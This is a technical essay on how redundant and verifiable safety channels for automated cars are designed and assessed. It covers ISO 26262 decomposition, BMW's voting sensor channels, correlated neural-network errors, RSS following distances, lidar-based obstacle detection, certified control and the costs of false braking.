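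With B(D) + B(D), the safety channel would need only ASIL B. But the main channel would need ASIL B too, and it would have to avoid the obstacle reliably without help. The manufacturer would lose most of the freedom that made an unrestricted network attractive.

A split applies to one requirement at a time, and a car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous. If either channel can brake the car, a missed obstacle causes a crash only when both channels miss it, but a false alarm from either is enough to cause unnecessary braking. Because the channels are redundant only against missed obstacles, the safety channel has to meet the false-braking requirement at its full ASIL, and the designers need some other protection against violent braking by the main channel, such as a limit on the commands the arbiter will forward.

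The safety channel also cannot switch everything off when it finds a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that ISO 26262 rests on the unstated assumption that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function is off. That assumption works for a lane-keeping aid with an attentive driver, but an automated car has to keep driving until it has stopped somewhere safe. The safety channel's share of the safety requirement therefore includes a working fallback.

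### BMW's traffic-jam system

Werling and colleagues tried to apply the rule to a safety channel that contains neural networks. Their main example concerns a vehicle stopped partly inside the lane. The requirement is rated ASIL B and has a permitted failure probability of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ per encounter. They simplified the architecture and chose numbers for clarity, so the figures illustrate the method, not the performance of the car BMW sells.

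In the example, the main channel is a "comfort channel" that does the normal driving. Three sensor channels, one each for radar, camera and lidar, monitor the road in parallel. Each sensor channel tracks the position and speed of objects and requests emergency braking if an object in the lane is closer than the safe distance. For a stationary object, the safe distance is the distance in the braking rule described earlier plus a margin for control errors. At 60 km/h, with braking of 7 m/s², a delay of half a second and a margin of one metre, it is about 29 metres.

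The car brakes if at least two of the three channels request it. In effect, the second channel to react determines when braking begins, as two invented cases at 60 km/h show:

| Radar detects at | Camera detects at | Lidar detects at | Braking request passes the vote at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 35 m | 12 m | 29 m | The car stops in time |
| 45 m | 18 m | 12 m | 18 m | The car hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h |

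With the vote, the car still brakes in time if one channel detects a hazard late or misses it, and it does not brake if only one channel raises a false alarm. If two channels could each brake the car alone, a false alarm from either would brake it.

The arbiter applies the emergency braking only if the comfort channel has not responded sufficiently. Werling and colleagues conclude that the comfort channel carries no safety-critical load. That amounts to splitting this requirement into B(B) + QM(B), so the three sensor channels, the voter and the arbiter must meet it in full.

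In the production system, the comfort channel also takes safety constraints into account, using the combined data of all the sensors. The system calculates a further set of constraints from each sensor separately. If the car violates the constraints from at least two sensors, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. Werling and colleagues note that this design strongly resembles a doer/checker/fallback architecture.

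In the example, all three tracking channels are neural networks. The developers train them on independently collected data sets to make simultaneous failures less likely. They also check the training and evaluation tools for errors that could affect the car. The distance checks, the voter and the arbiter are simple deterministic programs that engineers can read and verify. The developers build the voter with ASIL B methods, which include automated code analysis and full line and branch coverage.

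### Two million clean trials

How could BMW demonstrate that the system misses the stopped vehicle no more than once in two million encounters? Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability from tests with

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_f + 1}{n + 2}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $n_f$ the number of failures. The added 1 and 2 prevent a short series of clean tests from producing an estimate of zero. If no trial fails, the estimate falls to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ after about two million trials.

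The scene occurs about once in 50 hours of driving, so two million encounters would take 100 million hours. A test-track crew staging one encounter every five minutes, day and night, would need 19 years.

Even then, the result would be an average estimate and not a safe upper limit. The formula treats every failure probability as equally plausible before testing. On that assumption, two million clean trials still leave a 37% chance that the true probability is above the target. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use a stricter standard:

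$$N \ge \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p_{\text{tol}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of failure-free trials, $p_{\text{tol}}$ is the highest tolerable failure probability, and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of wrongly passing an unsafe system. For a 5% risk, BMW's target would require about six million failure-free trials.

Redundancy offers a way to avoid most of this testing. Werling and colleagues imagine 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians in which the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The formula gives failure probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, at least two of them miss the same pedestrian with a probability of

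$$p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1(1-p_2)p_3 + (1-p_1)p_2p_3 + p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Each of the first three terms covers a miss by exactly two sensors, and the last covers a miss by all three.

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system as a black box would take roughly 100,000 failure-free trials. The 1,000 encounters are enough only because the calculation assumes that the channels fail independently.

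The result is still 22 times too high for the stopped-vehicle requirement. To reach $5 \times 10^{-7}$ with three equally good channels, each could miss about one encounter in 2,450. About 2,450 encounters without a miss would support that estimate, and all three sensors could be tested in the same encounters. Assuming independence therefore reduces the testing needed by a factor of about 800.

Late detections can cause crashes as well as missed ones, so Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the blocked-lane scene, drawing the detection distances, braking errors and positions of the stopped vehicle from statistical models. They estimated a rate of severe or fatal injuries of $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, about seven times the rate they had assumed for human drivers in all situations combined.

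The main cause was speed, because a faster car detected the vehicle later and needed more room to stop. Less filtering of the sensor signals would have saved time but caused more false braking, and a lower top speed would have made the system much less useful. In the fleet data, the blocking vehicles came from congestion in the neighbouring lane, so the designers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. This brought the risk within the budget without improving any of the networks.

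### Why the sensor channels stay at ASIL B

The vote also prevents a software or hardware error in a single sensor channel from determining what the car does. Werling and colleagues argue that this could justify a lower ASIL for each channel. But ISO 26262 requires every channel to comply with the original requirement by itself, and none does, because each sometimes misses an obstacle even when it has no fault. All three channels therefore keep ASIL B.

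A calculation shows why this condition matters. Suppose each channel misses the stopped vehicle once in 2,500 encounters, a probability $q$ of $4 \times 10^{-4}$. If the errors are independent, the vote fails with a probability of about $3q^2$, or $4.8 \times 10^{-7}$, just within the limit. Now suppose a bug prevents the camera channel from detecting the vehicle in this kind of scene. The vote then fails if either the radar or the lidar channel misses the vehicle, so the probability of failure rises to about $2q$, or $8 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 1,600 times the limit.

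The same arithmetic also supports the case for some reduction. Let $f$ be the probability that a software fault disables a given channel during an encounter. If faults and misses are all independent, the system meets its target as long as

$$3(q + f)^2 \le 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

If the developers improve $q$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, then $f$ can also be about $2 \times 10^{-4}$. A single channel would have to keep its software faults below $5 \times 10^{-7}$, so redundancy loosens the software requirement by a factor of about 400. Under ISO 26262, the designers get no credit for this, because no channel meets the requirement alone.

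Werling and colleagues propose that a revised standard should allow such credit. Developers would use industry-agreed assumptions to calculate how software faults and performance limits interact. Werling and colleagues also suggest linking each ASIL to a range of failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does for its safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For example, a SIL 2 function that acts only on demand may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands.

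Agreeing on the assumptions would be difficult. The calculation needs a value for $f$, but software reliability has no accepted statistical test, so a number attached to ASIL A or B would be a convention based on experience. A bug may also disable a channel in every scene of a certain kind, as in the example of the silenced camera, rather than at random in one encounter in 5,000.

If the standalone condition did not apply to missed detections, it would leave out the case that matters most in the calculation, in which one channel has a bug and another, working normally, misses the obstacle. Some engineers might still argue that it does not apply, because ISO excludes "nominal performance" from the scope of Part 9. They could treat a miss by a fault-free detector as a matter for ISO 21448 alone. Each channel would then satisfy the original requirement whenever it worked as specified, and the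 designers could lower its ASIL.

Because braking requires at least two votes, even a perfect lidar channel could not brake the car if the radar and camera channels both missed the vehicle. A design in which any single channel can brake avoids this problem but has more false alarms.

Imperfect perception blocks the reduction whether or not a channel uses neural networks, since hand-written detectors would miss obstacles too. Different sensors also rarely duplicate each other completely. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes this as incomplete redundancy, in which each sensor preserves a different part of the information the car needs. That variety helps when one sensor is blinded, but it also makes any single sensor less likely to meet the whole requirement alone.

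### When channels share their failures

Every saving so far depends on independence. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million demands. If a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both, the probability of a joint failure is

$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

where $p$ is the failure probability of each channel. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model.

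| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million demands |
| 1% | About once in 1 million |
| 10% | About once in 100,000 |
| 50% | About once in 20,000 |

If a tenth of the failures are shared, joint failures become a thousand times more frequent than if none were. Almost all joint failures then come from the shared causes, so eliminating the failures that aren't shared would hardly reduce their frequency.

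The share is also hard to measure. With $\beta$ at 10%, testers would see about ten joint failures in a million demands, and far fewer if the channels were more reliable. Werling and colleagues mention the beta-factor model but warn that its parameters are hard to estimate from such rare events.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share a weakness. Werling and colleagues give the example of stationary objects, which both radar and lidar software can struggle to distinguish from the background. Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects an obstacle and lengthens its braking distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds calibration errors, which can shift the measured positions of objects while every sensor still appears to work normally, and software faults that freeze or delay data before the system combines it.

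Networks can also share causes of failure that are unrelated to the sensors. Three teams might each collect their own data but use the same labelling instructions. If those instructions do not mention overturned trailers, all three networks may learn to ignore such trailers.

Werling and colleagues try to account for such causes by estimating each channel's performance separately for each kind of scene, so that the estimate reflects, for example, the difficulty of stationary objects. They also vary factors such as the obstacle's angle and the car's speed on a test track, and include in the model any factor that affects several channels.

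The choice of tests can determine whether a factor's effect on detection is found. In an illustration with artificial data, 100 tests that changed one factor at a time did not show that the angle of the stopped vehicle affected detection. Another 96 tests, covering all 16 combinations of four factors, showed that it did and that the effect depended on the car's speed.

Outright misses are too rare to model in this way. Werling and colleagues instead justify assuming that the three networks' misses are independent by citing their different sensors and separate training data. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it is not a measurement of how often the networks miss the same object.

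*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) is more cautious about testing channels separately. Developers can set a target for each channel only if they show that the channels share no failure modes, or if they account for the shared ones in their statistics. In most cases they can do this only for parts of a function, because a fully independent second channel for something as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable.

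### How often separate networks err together

Gottschalk and colleagues measured shared errors directly by training pairs of small networks to classify pictures. They used the correlation $\rho$ between the networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors coincide only by chance and 1 if both networks always err on the same pictures. When both networks rarely fail, the probability that they fail together is

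$$P \approx \rho p + p^2$$

The formula has almost the same form as the beta-factor model. The second network is as useful as an independent one only if $\rho$ is about as small as $p$.

The correlations were much larger than that. For two networks trained on the same pictures, $\rho$ was 0.71 for handwritten letters and about 0.74 for photographs of animals and vehicles. Training the networks on separate pictures lowered $\rho$ to about 0.58 for the letters and 0.66 for the photographs. Changing the network structure or starting weights made almost no difference.

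For letters, each separately trained network was wrong on about 10.4% of the pictures. Two independent networks with that error rate would both be wrong on 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on about 6.5%, so when one network is wrong, the other is also wrong about six times out of ten.

Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the pictures into eight groups by the networks' combined uncertainty and found that errors overlapped most where uncertainty was lowest. The correlation was close to 1 in the least uncertain groups, even when the networks were trained on separate data, and about 0.25 in the most uncertain group. Mislabelled test pictures may explain part of this. If the pattern also holds on the road, a checker could not rely on the main channel's confidence to detect a shared mistake.

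They also tried to train the networks to make different mistakes by penalising a network for repeating the other's mistake. A mild penalty raised the pair's accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but this was of little use because the average accuracy of the individual networks fell from over 91% to about 72%.

Using different views of the object reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. At least one network was right 97% of the time, compared with almost 100% if their errors had been independent. This supports BMW's choice to use different sensors as well as separate data, but a correlation of 0.25 is still far too high to treat the networks as independent.

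These are toy experiments. The networks were tiny, and their error rates of 10 to 30% were far higher than a safety channel can allow. The five views came from the same digit data, whereas radar and cameras measure different physical properties. The correlation between rare errors in a large radar network and a large camera network could be much lower, or it could be higher because only the hardest scenes would still cause errors. The experiments show that separate training does not guarantee independence, but they do not give a value of $\rho$ for a car.

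Measuring that value on the road would require an enormous amount of data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera frames developers would need to demonstrate directly that a perception system causes far fewer deaths than human drivers do. Under their most favourable assumptions, the results were:

| What developers test | Labelled frames needed |
|---|---|
| The complete system | 1.5 trillion |
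| Two independent subsystems, separately | 52 million |
| Two subsystems with a correlation of 0.01, separately | 37 billion |

Labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Labelling 52 million is achievable, but that number is enough only if developers already know that the subsystems are independent. Showing that the correlation between the subsystems' errors is low enough would take about as many frames as testing the complete system, so statistics alone cannot justify the smaller number. Developers also need physical reasons to expect different errors, and tests for specific shared causes.

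Larger models may make the problem worse. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found correlated errors throughout its experiments, particularly when models used similar algorithms, the same training data or the same foundation model (a large general-purpose network adapted to particular tasks). A main channel and a checker built from one foundation model could inherit the same weakness, even if separate teams finish training them on separate data.

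*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) concludes that a single machine-learning channel cannot reach SIL 3. For driverless freight trains, it recommends pairing a neural network with a channel that uses conventional image processing, which is intended to make their errors independent. The voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does.

Different methods probably do reduce shared errors, but conventional software does not guarantee independence either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of the same program on a million inputs. An AI coding agent wrote each version, and none contained a neural network. Twenty-seven versions never failed. The failures of the other 21 coincided more often than chance would explain.

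## Safety channels built without neural networks

One way to keep the main channel and its checker from sharing errors is to build the checker on different principles, without a neural network. Similarly, the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) cites this arrangement as a model for cars.

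The trusted part should be small because proving software correct takes so much work. seL4, an operating-system core with a full correctness proof, has about 10,000 lines of code, but the proof took some 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. A driving system is far larger and has no complete specification to prove it against, whereas a checker of a few dozen lines is a realistic target for proof.

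A car's checker also has to detect what is on the road, which normally requires a neural network. Jackson and colleagues want a checker to be verifiable (simple enough for proof or exhaustive testing), tolerant (it intervenes only when the plan is dangerous) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions). Verifiability is easy to combine with either of the other two. A checker that never lets the car move is sensitive, one that never intervenes is tolerant, and both are trivial to verify. A checker that is both tolerant and sensitive needs good perception, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify perception that good.

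### A safe following distance

The best-known simple rules for a checker are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed them at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They turned common-sense duties, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

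$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most the rear car may accelerate before it responds.
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least it must brake afterwards.
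- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe gap is the difference, about 43 metres.

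If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than expected and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved this again with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, and extended the result to executable code.

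The gap depends heavily on the chosen values. If the rear car is also sure to brake at 8 m/s², 14 metres is enough. If the front car might stop instantly, the gap must be 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, since very cautious ones would bring traffic to a standstill and less cautious ones would leave more situations that the proof doesn't cover.

A programmer could write this check in a dozen lines, but the formula depends on perception for the front car's position and speed. If perception misses the front car, the checker cannot apply the formula and accepts the plan. If the front car drives at 15 m/s and perception estimates 20 m/s, the checker accepts a gap of 43 metres when the rule requires 54. BMW's safety-distance check also depends on perception, because neural networks supply its distances.

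Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and propose at least two independent subsystems for detecting any object, which again requires evidence that the subsystems fail independently. Researchers still use RSS, for instance in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), but it checks driving decisions and so cannot replace reliable detection.

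### Detecting obstacles by their shape

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues tried to provide that detection with a lidar program with no trained parts. They began with four fatal crashes that US investigators had examined. In three, the car had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier's cushion in its path. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring them. The researchers concluded that a safety channel must detect an obstacle and measure its distance, but doesn't need to identify it.

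The program they analysed, Depth Clustering, detects obstacles from the slope between neighbouring lidar points. A lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a slightly different angle. In each direction, the program starts with the reflection from the lowest laser and calculates the slope from each point to the next one up. The slope is close to 0° on a flat road and 90° on the back of a truck. If it changes by more than 10°, the program marks an obstacle. For example, if one laser hits a flat road at 39 metres and the next hits a box at 40 metres, 30 centimetres above the road, the slope between the points is about 17° and the program marks the box.

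This simplicity makes a proof possible. If two lasers hit an upright surface, the slope goes from 0° to 90° in two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more. The program therefore can't classify the surface as road, whether it belongs to a pedestrian or an overturned trailer. If only one laser hits the object, detection depends on the slope, which engineers can calculate in advance. Bansal and colleagues calculated the height of the shortest object that the program is certain to detect at each distance, and extended the analysis to leaning and raised objects, sloping roads and measurement noise. For the lidar in a public data set from Waymo, a robotaxi company, this minimum height stayed below half a metre in the cases they plotted, out to 75 metres.

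This gives the program the predictable behaviour that large image networks lack. The guarantee holds under three conditions:

1. Every beam that hits something solid returns a strong enough reflection. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can violate this condition, as can very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces.
2. The object is wide enough for a beam to hit it, which at 75 metres means less than 18 centimetres.
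3. At least one beam hits the road in front of the object. With Waymo's roof lidar, objects closer than 6.7 metres need an additional sensor.

Bansal and colleagues tested the program on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data:

| Labelled obstacles | Count |
|---|---|
| All, excluding road signs | 98,224 |
| Far enough away for the roof lidar | 93,030 |
| Posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
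| Detected, according to an automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Apparently missed | 163 |

They then examined the 163 apparent misses by hand and found that none was real. In 153 cases, the human-drawn label was larger than the object or out of place. The other 10 were consecutive images of one vehicle that the program had detected but split into two boxes.

The count of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers judged their own program's apparent failures and the same vehicles appear in many images. Even 7,565 independent trials without a miss would show only that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500, at the 5% risk used earlier for BMW's target. The assurance comes mainly from the geometry, and the test makes it more believable that the conditions hold in clear weather.

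The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The complete program then groups points and filters out noise, and a filter could discard a real obstacle. The test did not measure false alarms.

### From detection range to speed limit

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built this detector into a safety channel. The channel compares the obstacles it detects with those the main channel has detected. If the main channel has missed one that the car could hit, the safety channel brakes. Otherwise, it does not intervene.

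The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles above a chosen height, as long as the car stays below

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

where $a$ is the car's braking, $L$ the longest computing delay and $D$ the distance within which the detector is reliable, minus a safety margin. In their simulation, braking at 7.5 m/s² with a delay of 0.01 seconds gave a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, for an obstacle as tall as the back of a saloon car.

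That limit implies reliable detection to only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Its 32 lasers were too far apart to guarantee enough hits on a car any further away. With the 64-laser Waymo lidar and 75 metres of reliable detection, the same formula would allow about 120 km/h. A manufacturer can therefore calculate how much a better sensor would raise the maximum speed, which nobody can do for a neural network.

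In 2,400 simulations, the car started 10 to 100 metres from a stationary vehicle, at 5 to 40 m/s. The main channel was Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. In a third of the runs, the stationary vehicle was deleted from Apollo's list of detected objects. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. Above it, the car crashed more often than such a car would.

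The assumed delay of 10 milliseconds is too short, because the slowest times measured for the safety channel's programs add up to 48 milliseconds. Using 48 milliseconds in the formula lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s, but waiting for sensor data would add further delay.

A more important restriction is that the safety channel responds only to objects the main channel misses. If a deer jumps into the road and the main channel misses it, the safety channel brakes. Once the main channel detects the deer, the safety channel releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues chose this design because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and their channel cannot determine when that is so. A main channel that detects everything but plans a dangerous trajectory would need another check, perhaps one based on RSS.

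### Evidence supplied by the main channel

Jackson and colleagues take a different approach, which they call certified control. The main channel must send the checker a certificate containing the proposed action and the sensor readings that show the action to be safe. The checker only has to verify that evidence, which is much easier than finding it, and does not interpret the scene itself.

Snow illustrates the benefit. A lidar picks up reflections from snowflakes close to the car. A simple checker that counts nearby reflections would either brake for snow or, with a higher threshold, overlook a motorcycle. A program that tells the two apart would be hard to verify. In certified control, the main channel may use any program it likes, including a neural network, to remove the snowflakes. It sends the remaining readings to the checker, which tests three things:

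- No reading is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- The readings extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
- The gaps between neighbouring readings are smaller than a set limit.

Each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the beam before it reached the point that reflected it. If the readings cover the lane densely, no object larger than the gaps between them can be within the stopping distance. The lidar signs its readings digitally, so the main channel can select them but can't alter them. If a network mistakes a motorcycle for snow and removes its reflections, it leaves a hole as large as the motorcycle. The checker then rejects the certificate, because no beam passed through the motorcycle and so no genuine reading can fill the hole.

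The checker took 32 lines of code, while the software that prepared the certificate took 2,162, including libraries, even without any machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved the checker's code correct by hand. They also used an automatic solver to confirm, for up to 100 readings, that a valid certificate rules out a large obstacle within the stopping distance.

The trials used a one-tenth-scale model car, with falling confetti as snow. The checker accepted the certificate when the road behind the confetti was clear. When the main channel was altered to wrongly remove thin obstacles (plastic cables representing fallen branches), the checker rejected the certificate. The trials demonstrate the mechanism but did not measure error rates on real roads.

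The certificate also has gaps in what it proves. It rules out only objects that are both taller and wider than the permitted spacing, so a thin pole or a slanting bar may go undetected. It also relies on a lane position determined elsewhere, so a main channel that misplaces the lane could supply valid evidence that the wrong strip of road is clear. Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate for lane markings but had not yet verified its checker.

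Another difficulty is that an end-to-end network does not naturally produce evidence for its decisions. For the lidar certificate, a separate program could probably select the readings once it had the planned path. Evidence for more complicated driving decisions would be harder to define.

### Bags, rocks and red lights

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a paper bag and a fallen rock can leave the same hole in a lidar certificate. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car doesn't need to tell the bag from the rock to avoid a collision. They show mathematically that avoiding every obstacle separately is the same as avoiding the whole area that obstacles occupy, so a map of that area is enough.

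The mathematics is right, but it leaves out the danger of braking for a harmless bag. Defenders can accept some unnecessary stops so that the vehicle never drives into a rock, which is reasonable if those stops are rare.

Some dangers, such as a red light, are not solid objects in the car's path. Bansal and colleagues leave road signs out of their minimum requirements because a car can avoid the obstacles it has detected without reading signs. But a car that runs a red light may enter a momentarily empty junction and be hit from the side. Their guarantee doesn't cover this collision because it applies only to stationary obstacles and those moving away. The main channel still has to obey the traffic rules, and any independent check that it does so would need to recognise signals.

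### Pedestrians who might step out

A geometric detector finds a person on the pavement as reliably as a lamp post of the same size, but it cannot distinguish the person, who might walk into the road, from the post. One cautious solution is to treat every object as a possible pedestrian. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7.5 m/s² needs almost two seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian accelerating at 2 m/s² can cover 3.4 metres. The car would therefore have to slow down for nearly every post and parked vehicle beside a city street.

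RSS avoids this with assumptions about reasonable behaviour. For a person standing in a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow half a second of acceleration at 2 m/s² followed by braking at the same rate, which gives a protected circle with a radius of only 50 centimetres. Where cars have priority, such as at a crossing where pedestrians have a red light, the car may drive as if people will stay on the pavement. It must brake if someone steps out while it still has a safe distance, but under RSS it is not responsible for hitting someone who steps out later than that.

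Assigning duties this way is sensible, and human drivers rely on similar assumptions. But it is a weaker guarantee than preventing collisions, and it depends on recognising pedestrians, crossings and traffic lights.

Defenders of a geometric channel can instead propose leaving prediction to the main channel and braking only when the person enters the car's path. If that happens 10 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, immediate braking at 7.5 m/s² reduces the impact speed to about 24 km/h. That could save a life, but a driver who had noticed the person looking at a phone near the kerb would have slowed down earlier. Learned monitors might detect such cues, though without a guarantee comparable to the geometric channel's.

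### Fog and rain

Bad weather violates the first condition of the lidar guarantee. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated lidar would then have a range of 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog.

They respond by adjusting the speed. With a range of 10 metres, the formula gives a limit of about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h, without allowing for a slippery road. In dense fog no speed is low enough, because the method needs a reflection from the road and the simulated lidar's lowest beam first reaches the road 3.9 metres away.

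A known limit is better than a network that becomes unreliable without warning, but the car still has to measure visibility to set its speed limit. Bansal and colleagues leave that measurement to other methods, and if it is wrong, the speed limit will be wrong too.

Certified control handles missing reflections more safely. In Bansal's design, a beam that never returns can leave an obstacle undetected, so the car drives on. In certified control, the missing beam leaves a gap in the evidence, and the checker rejects the certificate if the gap is too large. As a result, the car may be unable to drive in fog even when the road is clear. Cameras and radar could help. Bansal and colleagues suggest combining several sensors with verifiable programs, but they had not yet done so.

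### The cost of braking for nothing

A checker examines the road so often that even very rare errors add up. At ten scans per second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. One false alarm in a million scans would stop the car about every 28 hours of driving.

Unnecessary braking can injure people. In 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two self-driving vehicles from Amazon's subsidiary Zoox after the vehicles braked suddenly, according to Fortune's *Amazon self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under U.S. investigation* (2024). Claims Journal (2025) reported injuries in both collisions. Zoox later recalled the software in 258 vehicles. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2025), lists a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk and a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind among the situations that could trigger hard braking.

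NHTSA has also investigated unwanted emergency braking in ordinary cars, covering an estimated 295,000 Hondas, after 475 reports that included three crashes and eight injuries. The notices do not attribute the braking to a geometric detection program, so neither case is evidence against geometric detection in particular, but both show that a safety channel must account for the risks of braking.

The risk of a rear-end collision depends on how hard the automated car brakes. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the following driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the automated car also brakes at 8 m/s², the following car hits it. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 11 metres. Under RSS the following driver would be to blame for the collision, but a motorcyclist in that position could still be seriously hurt.

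Designers can therefore brake gently while there is still time, or wait for several scans to confirm an obstacle. At 20 m/s the car travels two metres in each extra tenth of a second, so waiting lowers the maximum speed from which it is guaranteed to stop in time. Perception Simplex also releases the brakes as soon as a false alarm disappears. In one run with an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, brief false alarms hardly affected the car's speed, but the run started at 1 m/s, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform at motorway speeds.

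Persistent false alarms are harder to handle. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined three false detections in a recorded scene. The one with the highest disruption score required braking of only 1.46 m/s², but over 24 frames that would have slowed the car by 17.5 m/s. Waiting for confirmation would not have removed this detection, because it lasted too long.

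A checker's value depends on the ratio of false stops to prevented crashes. If one false stop in 1,000 leads to a serious crash, the checker does more good than harm only if it makes fewer than 1,000 false stops for every equally serious crash it prevents. Three of the 475 Honda reports involved a crash, or about one in 160. Drivers are probably more likely to report an event that ends in a crash, so the true share is likely lower. Bansal and colleagues have not published the false alarm rate needed for this comparison.

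### When the stop is dangerous

Törngren and colleagues' warning about dangerous places to stop applies to any checker that brakes. Certified control adds the risk that the car may stop on a clear road if a bug in the main channel produces a bad certificate. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to halt a car whose software has failed, but admit that this becomes "more problematic when safety interventions are themselves risky". They mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system shut down after a software error. Nobody can be certain whether the flight would have succeeded if the system had ignored the error.

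Defenders can reply that not braking is often worse. If the main channel has missed a stationary truck, stopping behind it is better than hitting it, even in a tunnel. Perception Simplex intervenes only in such cases.

Braking is not always the best way to avoid a collision. In the same recorded scene, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* analysed a missed vehicle in the car's own lane. Braking to avoid it would have required at least 10 m/s², the top of the scale and more than most of the designs above assume a car can achieve. A gentle lane change would have required a sideways acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s².

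RSS permits such a manoeuvre if it does not cause another accident. To meet that condition, the safety channel has to locate the next lane and detect any vehicle approaching in it from behind. The lidar methods of Bansal and Jackson can establish that a stretch of road is currently free of sizeable objects, which is enough to decide when to brake. They do not yet provide what a fallback needs to choose a safe place to stop and drive there through traffic.

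## Neural networks as part of the safety channel

Hand-written programs are poor at finding a free lane or recognising a red light in camera images, so designers who want the safety channel to do such jobs usually turn to neural networks. The harm that a network's mistake can do there depends on the network's role:

| Role of the network | If it overlooks a danger | If it raises a false alarm | What a fixed rule can still do |
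|---|---|---|---|
| Perception that feeds a fixed rule | The rule has no object to react to, and the car drives on | The car brakes for nothing | Cap the braking, or wait for a second sensor to agree |
| Detection of inputs unlike the training data | The system trusts an output it should doubt | The system discards a correct output, or slows down needlessly | Determine which action follows an alarm |
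| Prediction of collision risk | The main channel continues without a warning | The car brakes, or the fallback takes over | Brake anyway once a detected object is too close |
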